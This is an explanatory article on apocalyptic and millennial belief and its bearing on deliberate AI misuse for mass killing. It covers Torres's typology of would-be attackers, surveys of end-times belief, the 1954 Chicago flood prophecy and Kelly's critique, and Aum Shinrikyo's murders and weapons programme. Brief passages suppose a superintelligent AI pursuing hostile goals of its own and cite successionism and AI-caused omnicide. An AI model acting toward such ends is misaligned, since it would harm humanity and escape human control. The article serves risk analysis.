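# Apocalyptic belief and the deliberate misuse of AI to cause mass death

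## What apocalyptic belief is and why it could matter for AI misuse

Eschatology is any teaching about how the world or human history ends. Many religions have one, and many people who accept such a teaching do not expect it to happen in their lifetimes. Apocalyptic belief is the narrower belief that the present world will soon end in an upheaval, whether caused by a god, nuclear war, a ruined climate or a machine that nobody can control. A few groups and individuals with such beliefs have tried to kill large numbers of people. The best known is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese new religious movement that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

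Advanced AI has revived interest in these cases. Part of the concern is catastrophic misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause mass death. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, uses Aum as its example and argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. AI has also become one of the ways people imagine the world ending. In *The internet's latest obsession*, Walker (2026) lists AI, war and economic fear among the things now feeding doomsday talk. Some people also believe that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did, a view known as successionism.

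### Kinds of millennialism

People who expect the end usually have some idea of what follows it. Millennialism, or millenarianism, is the belief that a perfected collective existence is coming, usually soon. In the classic definition, by Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval and Reformation Europe, believers expect supernatural agents to save them as a group, on this earth, soon and suddenly, and to make life perfect rather than just better. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, loosens most of these conditions. Some movements expect a heavenly salvation, or an incomplete one, or expect humans to do part of the work. Not all expect the change soon. A Korean movement called the Rectified Confucian Way teaches that its perfect society began in 1988 and will arrive in full gradually, through family rituals and etiquette camps for children.

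Catastrophic millennialism is the belief that the old world must be destroyed before the new one begins. In its familiar Christian form, believers expect Jesus to return, end the world as we know it, defeat Satan and set up God's kingdom. Progressive millennialism is the belief that the new world will come through steady improvement instead. Wessinger developed this category, which she first called "progressive messianism", while studying Annie Besant, a British social reformer who announced the coming of a "World Teacher" whose message would let humanity build a new civilisation. Avertive apocalypticism is the belief that the end is near but the right action can prevent it. For example, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group, chanted invocations to hold off catastrophe.

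Both catastrophic and progressive millennial movements can be violent. Wessinger once thought of the progressive kind as peaceful, but changed her mind when contributors to a book she was editing classed Mao's Great Leap Forward, the Khmer Rouge and Nazism as progressive millennial movements. About thirty million people starved in the Great Leap Forward, and about two million died under the Khmer Rouge. Nazism was also partly avertive, since its leaders believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless Germans killed them first. All three movements divided humanity into the saved and their enemies, and were ready to make the new world by force. Most millennial movements have neither killed nor tried to. A group's beliefs can also change. One that feels persecuted tends to expect catastrophe more strongly, while one that has settled into society may postpone the end to some distant, unspecified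 date.

### Why motive matters

Most people who use violence for a political purpose need some people to survive it. A separatist wants a state for a people, a revolutionary wants a society to run, and a government at war wants territory or safety. Their opponents can therefore deter them by threatening something they value, such as their own lives or homeland, or bargain with them by offering some of what they want. Attackers who depend on supporters must also consider how much killing those supporters will tolerate, and this can restrain a group that no state can threaten.

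Threats and concessions don't work well on a person who wants the world to end, because that person has no homeland to lose and sees no concession short of the end as worth having. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, quotes the former CIA director James Woolsey on groups that refuse a seat at the table because they "want to destroy the table and everyone sitting at it".

The contrast is less clear in practice, because apocalyptic groups that kill have generally expected to survive the apocalypse themselves. Aum taught that people with great karma, and people under its protection, would survive Armageddon. Such a group still has something to lose, so a threat to its leader or property might deter it. But it has little reason to spare outsiders, most of whom it already expects to die.

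More broadly, Torres complains that people who study threats to human survival have written at length about weapons but hardly at all about who would use them. The danger depends on both. A world whose peaceful, compassionate people had many devices capable of wiping them out would be safer than a world whose warlike people had only one, even though an inventory of weapons would make the first world look more dangerous.

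AI matters here as a tool, and researchers call the amount it improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with other available tools, "uplift". If uplift is small, the rare person who wants to cause mass death remains about as incapable as before, but if it is large, fewer attempts fail for lack of skill and the number of people with the motive matters more.

### Who would press the button

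To isolate motive, Torres imagines a future in which every person on Earth has access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to place no value on their own survival and want everyone else dead. That rules out nearly all states and political terrorists, as well as most suicide attackers, who die so that their own group can live. Torres sets less extreme conditions for stagnation, the paper's term for permanently crippling civilisation, which a person could seek without wishing to die or to kill.

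The paper then sorts those who might press into five types:

- **Superintelligence**, meaning an AI that exceeds human ability and pursues goals of its own. This lies outside misuse by people, with the exception that somebody might build such a system to be hostile on purpose. Torres counts that person as a danger too.
- **Idiosyncratic actors**, who have private grievances. Torres's examples are the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who in 2004 drove an armoured bulldozer through the buildings of a town with which he had a zoning dispute. Heemeyer was the only person to die.
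- **Ecoterrorists**, who blame humanity for the ruin of nature. James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010, wanted people to stop having children. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society and had no wish to end the species.
- **Religious terrorists**, above all apocalyptic ones. Some of these groups turn on the world, as Aum and Islamic State did. Others turn on themselves: 39 members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft.
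- **Rogue states**, which might impose a lasting global tyranny but have no use for an empty planet.

Torres thinks the idiosyncratic type probably has the most potential members. As of 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that had combined suicide with omnicide, the deliberate killing of all humans. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is a counterexample to the ecological case, since it is pro-extinction (it holds that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist) but rejects violence and coercion.

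The scheme is more useful than the examples. Torres's judgement that the Columbine killers would have pressed the button is a guess, because they hated their schoolmates but may not have hated all of humanity. Pressing a button also requires no skill or accomplices and leaves no time for second thoughts, whereas a real plot can last months or years, during which members quarrel, lose their faith or talk to the police. The test therefore identifies people with a motive, many of whom would never manage to carry out an attack. It becomes a better guide to real danger only to the extent that AI makes carrying out an attack more like pressing a button.

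An attacker's motive does not determine their goal, either. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, a later reassessment of the same framework, distinguishes four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. An attack may also kill more people than the attacker intended. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort hypothetical disasters by who meant to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. They count a disaster as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died. By that definition, a group need not want extinction to be a concern.

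### Four attitudes to the end

People called "doomsday believers" may expect the end of the world, welcome it, try to hasten it or try to prevent it, and these attitudes have very different consequences.

People can expect the end while dreading it, and often without doing anything about it. Those who welcome it can be just as passive. A Christian who looks forward to the return of Jesus may be content to leave the date to God. Hastening the end requires a further belief, that human action can bring it forward, and a decision to act for that purpose. Foreseeing that one's actions might hasten the end is different from intending them to. Neiheisel and Djupe (2026), in *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, report that the US vice president told a podcaster he "wouldn't be shocked" to be living in the end time, and that he had come to terms with the possibility that his decisions might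 hasten it. His remarks combine expectation with a sense of responsibility, but they are not evidence that he wants to bring the end about.

Trying to prevent the end of the world is harmless when believers do it by chanting or praying. It becomes dangerous when they decide that particular people are causing the catastrophe, because killing those people can then look like a way to save everyone else. Both trying to hasten the end and trying to prevent it give believers a reason to act, so either can lead to violence.

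Only a minority of people welcome human extinction, as opposed to a religious end of the world that leads to a better one. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would regard extinction within the next hundred years. In two American samples, 6.5% and 6.8% called it a good outcome, as did 9.1% in a Chinese sample. Between a fifth and somewhat more than a quarter thought it neither good nor bad. The samples were small, from 143 to 251 people, and answering a survey question takes little effort, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would act to bring extinction about.

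### How common the belief is

Expecting the end is far more common. *About four-in-ten U.S. adults believe…* (Diamant, 2022) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 US adults in April 2022, in which 39% said that "we are living in the end times" and 58% said that we are not. The share changes with the wording of the question. When Neiheisel and Djupe asked whether we are entering "the prophesied End Times", 33% agreed in 2021 and 29% in 2023. In a national survey on political violence, *Single-year change in views of democracy and society*, 19% agreed strongly or very strongly in 2022 that the chaos in America was evidence of the biblical end times, and another 24% agreed somewhat. Both shares were slightly lower a year later.

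Questions of this sort show how many people expect the end and very little about what they think it will be. The fullest attempt to fill that in comes from the psychologist Matthew Billet and three co-authors. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse…*, built a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in all, in Canada and the United States. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults in a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and plan of analysis before collecting the data. The 25 items measure five things:

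- how close the end feels
- how far humans will cause it
- how far a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much personal control the respondent feels over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

About one in three respondents said that the world would end within their lifetime. This figure is close to poll results, but it isn't a direct national estimate because the researchers recruited across six groups (Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and the nonreligious). Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by "the end" some people mean extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the planet.

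Each respondent then read about one kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Technological risks included AI. Respondents rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. Extreme action included spending 10% of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

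People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more supportive of extreme action against them, which counts against the idea that such believers stop caring about the future. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe. Those who thought the end was under divine control were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk, but they were also more supportive of extreme action against it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, notes that the researchers find this last result puzzling, and it held after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

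Billet has suggested an explanation for the first half: people who expect a utopia afterwards, and believe they have a part to play in reaching it, may be able to tolerate threats that distress others. The second half is harder to explain. The questions about extreme action may measure a desire for upheaval as well as a wish for safety, since someone who wants the present order to end might favour overthrowing the government whatever the stated reason. The published results do not settle the question.

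The study has two limits as evidence about mass killing. It is correlational, so it cannot show that beliefs about the end produce these attitudes; some other trait might produce both. It also did not measure violence. Supporting martial law on a questionnaire is very different from being willing to hurt someone, and even the item about overthrowing the government does not measure what respondents would personally do. Neiheisel and Djupe come somewhat closer to measuring conduct. They found that apocalyptic belief is associated with anti-democratic attitudes, preparation for disaster and hoarding guns, but people who stockpile supplies and guns may never attack anyone.

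If the polls are even roughly right, tens of millions of American adults think they are living near the end of the world. Only a handful of groups and some individuals with such beliefs are known to have plotted mass killing, in any country and over several decades, so belief alone is a very poor way to identify a plotter. Aum's leaders went from expecting Armageddon to trying to start it, but a vast number of people who shared that expectation have never harmed anyone.

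## The Chicago flood prophecy of 1954 and what happens when prophecies fail

Belief that the world will end rarely leads to killing, so something else must separate the few groups that plot violence from the many that wait. One possible factor is a failed prophecy, meaning a dated or checkable prediction that does not come true. Believers might then give up, or they might become more committed. A group that grew more committed with each failure could eventually try to cause the catastrophe it had predicted. The most famous evidence that failure strengthens belief comes from a small group near Chicago in 1954, but much of that evidence has turned out to be unreliable.

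### What Dorothy Martin predicted

Dorothy Martin was a housewife in Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, who believed that beings from other planets were sending her messages. She recorded the messages by automatic writing, letting what she believed was an outside force guide her pen. According to the messages, a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

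Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Both had been Christian missionaries. Charles sent warnings of the flood to editors and publishers in August and September. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, then read a newspaper story about Martin and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers.

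On 20 December the followers gathered at Martin's house. They had removed the metal from their clothes and practised a password for boarding a saucer. Martin sent them out to the back yard more than once, but no saucer came. Early the next morning she received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The followers, who had turned away most reporters until then, contacted the press themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the saucers still came.

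Festinger, Riecken and Schachter told this story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), where Martin appears as "Marian Keech". They explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has seen or done. A believer who has given up a job for a prophecy cannot easily admit that it was false, and cannot deny that the flood never came. Explaining the failure away relieves some of the discomfort, and an explanation is easier to believe when other people believe it too. The psychologists therefore predicted that disappointed believers would try harder to win converts. They expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) set out in *When The Bombs Drop*:

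- Members hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they act.
- They have committed themselves by doing things that are hard to undo.
- The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
- Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
- Members have the support of other believers.

The psychologists reported that Martin's group behaved as they had predicted. Committed members who waited together kept their faith and sought publicity, although they had shown little interest in converts before. Members who faced the failure alone were more likely to leave. The psychologists applied the same idea to the Millerites, American Christians who had expected Jesus to return in 1844, and implied that it might explain why Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

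### Kelly's case against the book

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) argues that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. He drew on 1950s UFO magazines and Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan, including a newly unsealed box of research notes.

The book's argument depends on the group having barely recruited before the flood date and then recruited eagerly afterwards, but Kelly found plenty of recruiting beforehand. Messages that Martin recorded in April and May 1954 instructed her to look for followers and spread the news. Another put Charles in charge of publicity and said Lillian should send copies to every flying saucer club in the country that they could contact. A magazine called *Roundhouse* printed Charles's August warning in September, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and printed a sequel in October, although the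 book says that apparently none of the fifty or more people who received the warning had published it. Martin also spread her beliefs among local children and teenagers, and parents complained.

Kelly also shows that the psychologists judged similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December a man came to Martin's door selling cemetery plots, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The psychologists counted this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an Air Force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, and they presented this as typical of the new enthusiasm. Some of Kelly's other evidence of early recruiting is weaker because it comes from notes made on 18 and 19 December. The saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of the book could reply that the disappointment had begun. That reply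 does not work for the magazine articles or the spring messages.

Kelly argues that belief in the prophecy died quickly. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership and no recruiting, and the group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of *The Saucerian*, a UFO magazine, that she had not really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. *When Prophecy Fails*, published after the *Saucerian* interview, still described her faith as "firm, unshaken and lasting".

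But the collapse took more than one night, and the failed prophecy was not its only possible cause. In the days after Christmas, Martin still insisted that aliens had mingled with the crowd on Christmas Eve. By then she was hiding from the police in another suburb, under threat of being sent to a mental hospital, and a Michigan court had taken custody of the Laugheads' youngest daughter because of doubts about Charles's sanity. Festinger, Riecken and Schachter blamed these troubles for the end of the movement, while Kelly blames the failed prophecy. The troubles came within days of the failure, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

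The most damaging material concerns the researchers' own conduct. Martin's followers took Riecken for a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. He wrote in his notes that he thought he could have taken over the movement. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Charles followed, and Riecken asked him for help with supposed doubts of his own. Charles explained why he could not let himself doubt: "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

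Charles's speech is probably the best illustration of dissonance in the affair, because he had lost his job and cited his sacrifices as a reason to keep believing. But he gave the speech because a man he revered had asked him for reassurance.

Other observers interfered as well. One of them, Elizabeth Williams, introduced herself to the Laugheads with an invented dream of being rescued from a flood, and later performed fake automatic writing for another member. Martin took the arrival of strangers like Williams as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When a relative's concerns led a university psychologist to check on the Laughead children, Williams told her to stop investigating. The researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news article on Kelly's work. With so many people reinforcing the faith, nobody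 can tell how the group would have behaved if left alone.

### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to Martin and the Laugheads' growing commitment to UFOs after 1954. In the paper, Kelly points out that Festinger and his co-authors expected disappointed Millerites to give up only the belief that events had refuted, not Christianity itself. By the same standard, Martin's continuing belief in aliens is no evidence that she still believed in the flood prophecy.

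Martin's later career gives each of them some support. She studied alien messages in Latin America with the Laugheads, took the name Sister Thedra, and taught at Mount Shasta in California and in the American Southwest. Kelly found no defence of the 1954 prophecy in the twenty-four volumes of her teachings that her followers compiled, and a woman who had attended a gathering Thedra organised in 1986 showed no knowledge of the prophecy. Yet thirty years later Martin was still predicting a similar disaster, though she had abandoned the date. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) opens with a 1985 message from "Mrs. Keech" that warns of fires and raging floods and promises that the obedient will come to no harm.

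Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws do much to weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance, and this seems right. The theory covers all kinds of conflict between beliefs and actions, and one badly observed group could neither prove nor refute it. It is also compatible with a group that falls apart, because giving up a belief removes the conflict too. Kelly's evidence undermines the narrower claim that committed believers respond to failure by recruiting. *When Prophecy Fails* makes other claims, and *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), a review of later research, objects that scholars had come to judge the whole book by that one.

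A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out the irony that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues made a bold prediction, saw it fail, and then tried to persuade the world that it had come true.

### Other groups whose dates passed

Later researchers looked for the same surge of recruiting elsewhere and mostly did not find it. In the first attempt, published in 1962, Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group whose prophet, called Mrs Shepard in the study, had led its members to expect a nuclear attack. About 135 people went into fallout shelters, and 103 of them stayed underground for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. They had many chances to seek converts but did not take them. Kelly counts this as a failure to replicate *When Prophecy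 Fails*, but that is true only of the recruiting, since both Balch and colleagues and Melton report that the members' faith held firm.

Hardyck and Braden suggested two reasons why these believers did not recruit. Outsiders had treated them fairly gently, so they had less need to justify themselves. They also belonged to a close community and may have got enough reassurance from each other.

Balch and colleagues had a better opportunity because they were present both before and after the date. They studied the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith, based in Missoula, Montana. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. Some had moved long distances to be near him or gone into debt building shelters. The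 researchers judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

The recruiting stopped. A group of believers from one shelter went to a restaurant that evening and ate without mentioning the bombs. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, with little response from his followers. At a meeting on 16 May he told them to teach as never before and brought a box of his books for them to hand out, but nobody took one. About 80 people had come to the dinner on the eve of the predicted war, but by late September only 11 attended a meeting. Most of the Missoula members still said they believed in Jensen, while almost all the believers in other states abandoned him.

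Balch and colleagues attribute the demoralisation to poor organisation. Mrs Shepard's shelters had an intercom, and her followers heard an explanation and faced reporters together. Jensen's followers were scattered across several places with no plan for keeping in touch, and did not meet as a group for over two weeks. This is a plausible explanation of why only one group came out triumphant. But the researchers also used Martin's group as an example of quick, confident leadership, and that part of the comparison relies on the version of events that Kelly has since challenged.

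Jensen's sect made many more predictions, which allowed a second team to study what happens when prophecies fail repeatedly. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty predicted dates between 1980 and 1995. Jensen set the first two, and his deputy Neal Chase set the other eighteen, most of which concerned a nuclear bomb in New York. After each failure the two leaders sent out press releases and urged members to recruit, much as Festinger's theory predicts. Chase once claimed a "100 percent track record". By 1986, however, ordinary members were preparing excuses before the date arrived, and most did not prepare for the disaster itself. In the 1990s they put their energy into committees, a choir and a public-access television programme. One former officer said members had become "desensitized".

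The Jehovah's Witnesses, a much larger group, have predicted the end several times. Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their history in 1970, and Richard Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses after a prophecy for 1975. According to Kelly, both found that failed predictions led to less recruiting or less successful recruiting.

### Whether groups survive

Many scholars of new religious movements (recently founded religious groups) gave up the claim about recruiting but still held that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Melton put this most strongly, writing that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". He meant that a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships, and that believers can use the rest to repair the damage. Often they decide that the event took place invisibly, which Melton calls spiritualisation. When Jesus did not return in October 1844, for example,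 the Millerite Hiram Edson concluded that Jesus had instead entered an inner part of a heavenly sanctuary on the predicted day. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of this idea and now have millions of members. Charles Laughead tried something similar when he told *The Saucerian* that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted".

Lorne Dawson reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in a 1999 review. He warned against relying on Martin's group, partly because so many of its members were researchers, but still thought from the record that many groups survive failed prophecies.

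Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, a separate paper from the one on Martin, argues that this is wrong and that the group usually ends. He blames survivorship bias, which arises when researchers mostly see the cases that lasted. Suppose that 100 small groups each predict the end of the world, and that 80 of them dissolve within a year. Thirty years later, a historian looks for all 100. The 20 survivors have members, newsletters and buildings, so the historian finds 18 of them. The 80 that dissolved left little behind, so the historian finds only 6. Because 18 of the 24 groups in the sample survived, the historian reports a survival rate of 75%, when the true rate was 20%.

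Kelly also disputes the individual cases. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly finds that, of Melton's five cases, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another cannot be checked. Dawson's list included a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, although according to his own source it no longer existed.

These corrections seriously weaken the claim that groups usually survive failed prophecies, but they do not fully establish that such failures destroy groups. The published cases are not a random sample, since researchers tend to hear of groups that get into the newspapers. New groups also often fold for other reasons. Kelly himself cites a historian's finding that many flying saucer clubs of the period lasted only months, though their beliefs had not been refuted. A fair test would compare groups whose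 prophecies failed with similar groups that never set a date.

Kelly also argues that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations or claims to be divine. This makes sense, because a Millerite could decide that Miller had misread the Bible and still believe in the Bible, while a follower who had trusted Martin's messages because they came from Martin had less to fall back on. Some groups are hard to classify because their leaders drew on both kinds of authority. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814, at the age of 64, that she would bear a holy child. She died without having one, and her successors taught that the child had gone straight to heaven. Most of her followers stayed, although her claim rested on her own visions as well as on the Book of Revelation. Jensen said that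 an angel had revealed his identity to him, but he based his dates on scripture.

### What the studies can say about violence

Researchers in this field usually measured whether members kept believing, whether they recruited and whether the group lasted. Few measured violence, though some would have seen it if it had occurred. Observers followed Jensen's sect on and off for sixteen years, through twenty failed dates for disasters that were supposed to kill huge numbers of people. They describe quarrels, gossip and a brief fight between two members of a shelter committee, but no attack on outsiders. Martin's followers, who had lost a great deal and faced jeering crowds and the threat of arrest, ran away.

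This is reassuring about ordinary believers, but it is weak evidence about rare and extreme cases. Suppose that one apocalyptic group in a thousand attempts mass killing, and that a failed prophecy makes an attempt ten times as likely. The risk after a failure would then be one in a hundred, and a researcher who studied a dozen such groups would still have almost a nine-in-ten chance of seeing no attempt. The groups in these studies were also willing to let strangers in. Jensen let the sociologists attend his meetings, which the leader of a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do.

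A failed prophecy could make a group more dangerous by changing who belongs to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed in his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* that doubters leave first after a shock, leaving a group that is more extreme on average. A commenter in the *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* discussion points out that the essay relied on *When Prophecy Fails*. The idea could still be true of some groups, but the Missoula evidence does not support it. Three of the four members who defected there in the first six months had been central figures, and those who stayed became less interested in the apocalypse.

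The leaders, Jensen and Chase, are a greater concern than the members because they stayed enthusiastic through every failure. Their followers' indifference limited what they could do. A leader whose followers lived under close control and immediately heard a single explanation for each failure might have kept more of them willing to act.

How a group explains the failure may matter even more. In a 1972 paper that Melton summarises, Zygmunt listed three ways in which groups adapt. They admit a mistake about the date, claim that the prophecy came true at least in part, or blame some force inside or outside the group for interfering. Blaming particular people gives believers someone to attack, which deciding that God was merciful or that the arithmetic was wrong does not. On the night the saucers failed to come, Martin warned of black beasts that would go to any length to break up groups like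 hers, but she named no human enemy. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State also had predictions fail, but both had already taught their members to see outsiders as enemies, so the failures alone cannot explain their violence.

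## Aum Shinrikyo and the Tokyo subway attack

Aum Shinrikyo began in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers. In its early years it taught that it could save everyone, but it later came to treat outsiders as enemies. By the end of March 1995 its members had killed more than two dozen people, worked on secret weapons for much of five years, and released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway.

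### Asahara and his followers

The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, grew up poor and partly blind in southern Japan. According to Wessinger's *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), he became a leader at a boarding school for the blind because he could see a little and the other children could not. He failed to get into university, sold herbal medicines, and in 1982 got into trouble with the law over them. By then he had joined a new religious movement, where he learned yoga and meditation. He left in 1984 to start his own group. In 1987 he began calling himself Shoko Asahara and renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo, or "Aum teaching of truth".

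Asahara said that gods had given him a mission to save the world and that he had reached full enlightenment in the Himalayas. His disciples owed him complete obedience. They bought vials of his blood to drink and rented electrical caps to align their thoughts with his. A pamphlet suggested that new members listen to recordings repeating that any doubts were "illusions caused by earthly desire". Asahara also claimed that he could not make a false prophecy, which made it hard for him to admit a mistake.

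Aum had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Between 1,100 and 1,250 of them were renunciants, who gave up their families and property to live in Aum's communes. The senior followers included doctors, a lawyer and science graduates of leading universities. According to a 2015 essay in Fair Observer, these followers joined because careers and consumer society seemed empty to them, and they helped develop the ideas that Aum later used to justify killing. The essay rejects the popular view that Asahara had brainwashed them.

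Aum's message was hopeful at first. In 1987 Asahara predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003 but promised that Aum could prevent it by opening centres in every country and gaining 30,000 renunciants. This was avertive apocalypticism, and Wessinger also sees early Aum as a progressive millennial movement because its communes were meant to spread until they became a perfect Buddhist kingdom called Shambhala.

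### The first killings

The plan depended on producing enlightened people quickly, and by the autumn of 1988 Asahara was frustrated with his disciples' progress. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, a scholarly profile of the group, he began beating members, including his wife, when they were reluctant to do their spiritual exercises. That autumn a follower, Terayuki Majima, died during ascetic training Asahara had ordered. Aum's leaders secretly burned the body, which was a crime, to avoid a scandal. They wanted Aum to be legally registered as a religion, which brought tax concessions and some protection from the state.

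Shuji Taguchi, who had taken part in the cover-up, then lost his faith and wanted to leave. He might have gone to the police. In February 1989 other members killed him on Asahara's orders.

Asahara justified this murder with a doctrine called *poa*. The word comes from Tibetan Buddhism and originally referred to rituals by which an advanced practitioner helps a dead person reach a better rebirth. Asahara had performed such rituals for members and their relatives. He now argued that a guru could help people in the same way by having them killed. In his view, Taguchi would have damaged the truth by exposing Aum, and the resulting bad karma would have kept him in hell for aeons, so Aum had saved him by killing him first. Asahara accepted that most people would call such a killing murder, but he called it "a splendid poa".

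Aum taught that everyone who lived in the material world was building up bad karma and heading for hell, so the argument for killing Taguchi could apply to any outsider.

The next targets were outsiders. Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing the families of Aum members, had discovered that Kyoto University had never tested Asahara's blood, contrary to Aum's claim that the university had found unique DNA in it. In early November 1989, before he could publish this, Aum members murdered him, his wife and their baby son. (Fair Observer misdates the murders to November 1990, after the election described below.) One of the killers, a doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, later said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him. The new version of *poa*, which Asahara had first used nine months earlier to excuse a murder, was now helping him recruit murderers.

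### The 1990 election and the approach of Armageddon

In late 1989 Aum founded a political party to spread its warnings. It ran 25 candidates, including Asahara, in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Its supporters campaigned in masks of Asahara's face and of an elephant-headed Hindu god while singing his name. Every candidate lost, and Asahara received only 1,783 votes. The press ridiculed him, and he blamed a conspiracy. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) incorrectly dates the defeat to 1989.

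That spring Asahara gathered about a thousand followers on the island of Ishigaki. He told them that the world had rejected its chance of salvation and that only Aum's members would survive the coming catastrophe. Aum set up its first laboratories for biological weapons in March or April.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* identifies the election as the apparent trigger for Aum's change from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The timing supports this, but the change had begun earlier. Asahara read the Book of Revelation in 1988, while ill and in despair about saving humanity by himself, and in 1989 he published two books on it that predicted destruction. While planning Sakamoto's murder, months before the vote, he also asked his disciples to name the most potent poison. The defeat probably made him seek far more victims, but he was already willing to kill and interested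 in unusual weapons.

Over the next five years Asahara moved the predicted date of Armageddon closer. In 1992 he said that it would come in 1999. In a book of his talks published in 1993 he changed the date to 1997, and in another, published eighteen days before the subway attack, he changed it to 1995. Wessinger suggests that he did this to attract recruits and make existing members more committed. Her suggestion fits the number of new renunciants, which rose from 43 in 1991 and 1992 to 524 between January 1993 and the summer of 1994.

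Leland Jensen's followers in Montana had lost interest in the apocalypse as one predicted date after another passed. Aum's members did not see a predicted date pass before the subway attack, because Asahara kept replacing distant dates with nearer ones. By the time of the attack, the hopeful prediction that Aum would gather enough renunciants to save the world had failed.

### Five years of weapons work

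Bleek calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Much of the evidence about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed and corresponded with former Aum leaders, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of that project, so his account is not an independent check on it. The former leaders were describing events from well over a decade earlier and had reason to play down their own part. At their trials, Aum's leaders said that Asahara had ordered the crimes, while he said that he was blind and that his disciples had not told him what was happening.

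Aum had enough money to pursue chemical and biological weapons, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on them. It reportedly built up more than a billion dollars in property, shares and other assets. Renunciants handed over everything they owned, other members made donations and paid for initiations, and Aum ran businesses including computer shops and noodle restaurants. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves. Rank-and-file members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

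The biological attacks failed. In 1990 Aum targeted two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice the attacks. Another series of attacks in Tokyo in 1993 caused no known human casualties. This time neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

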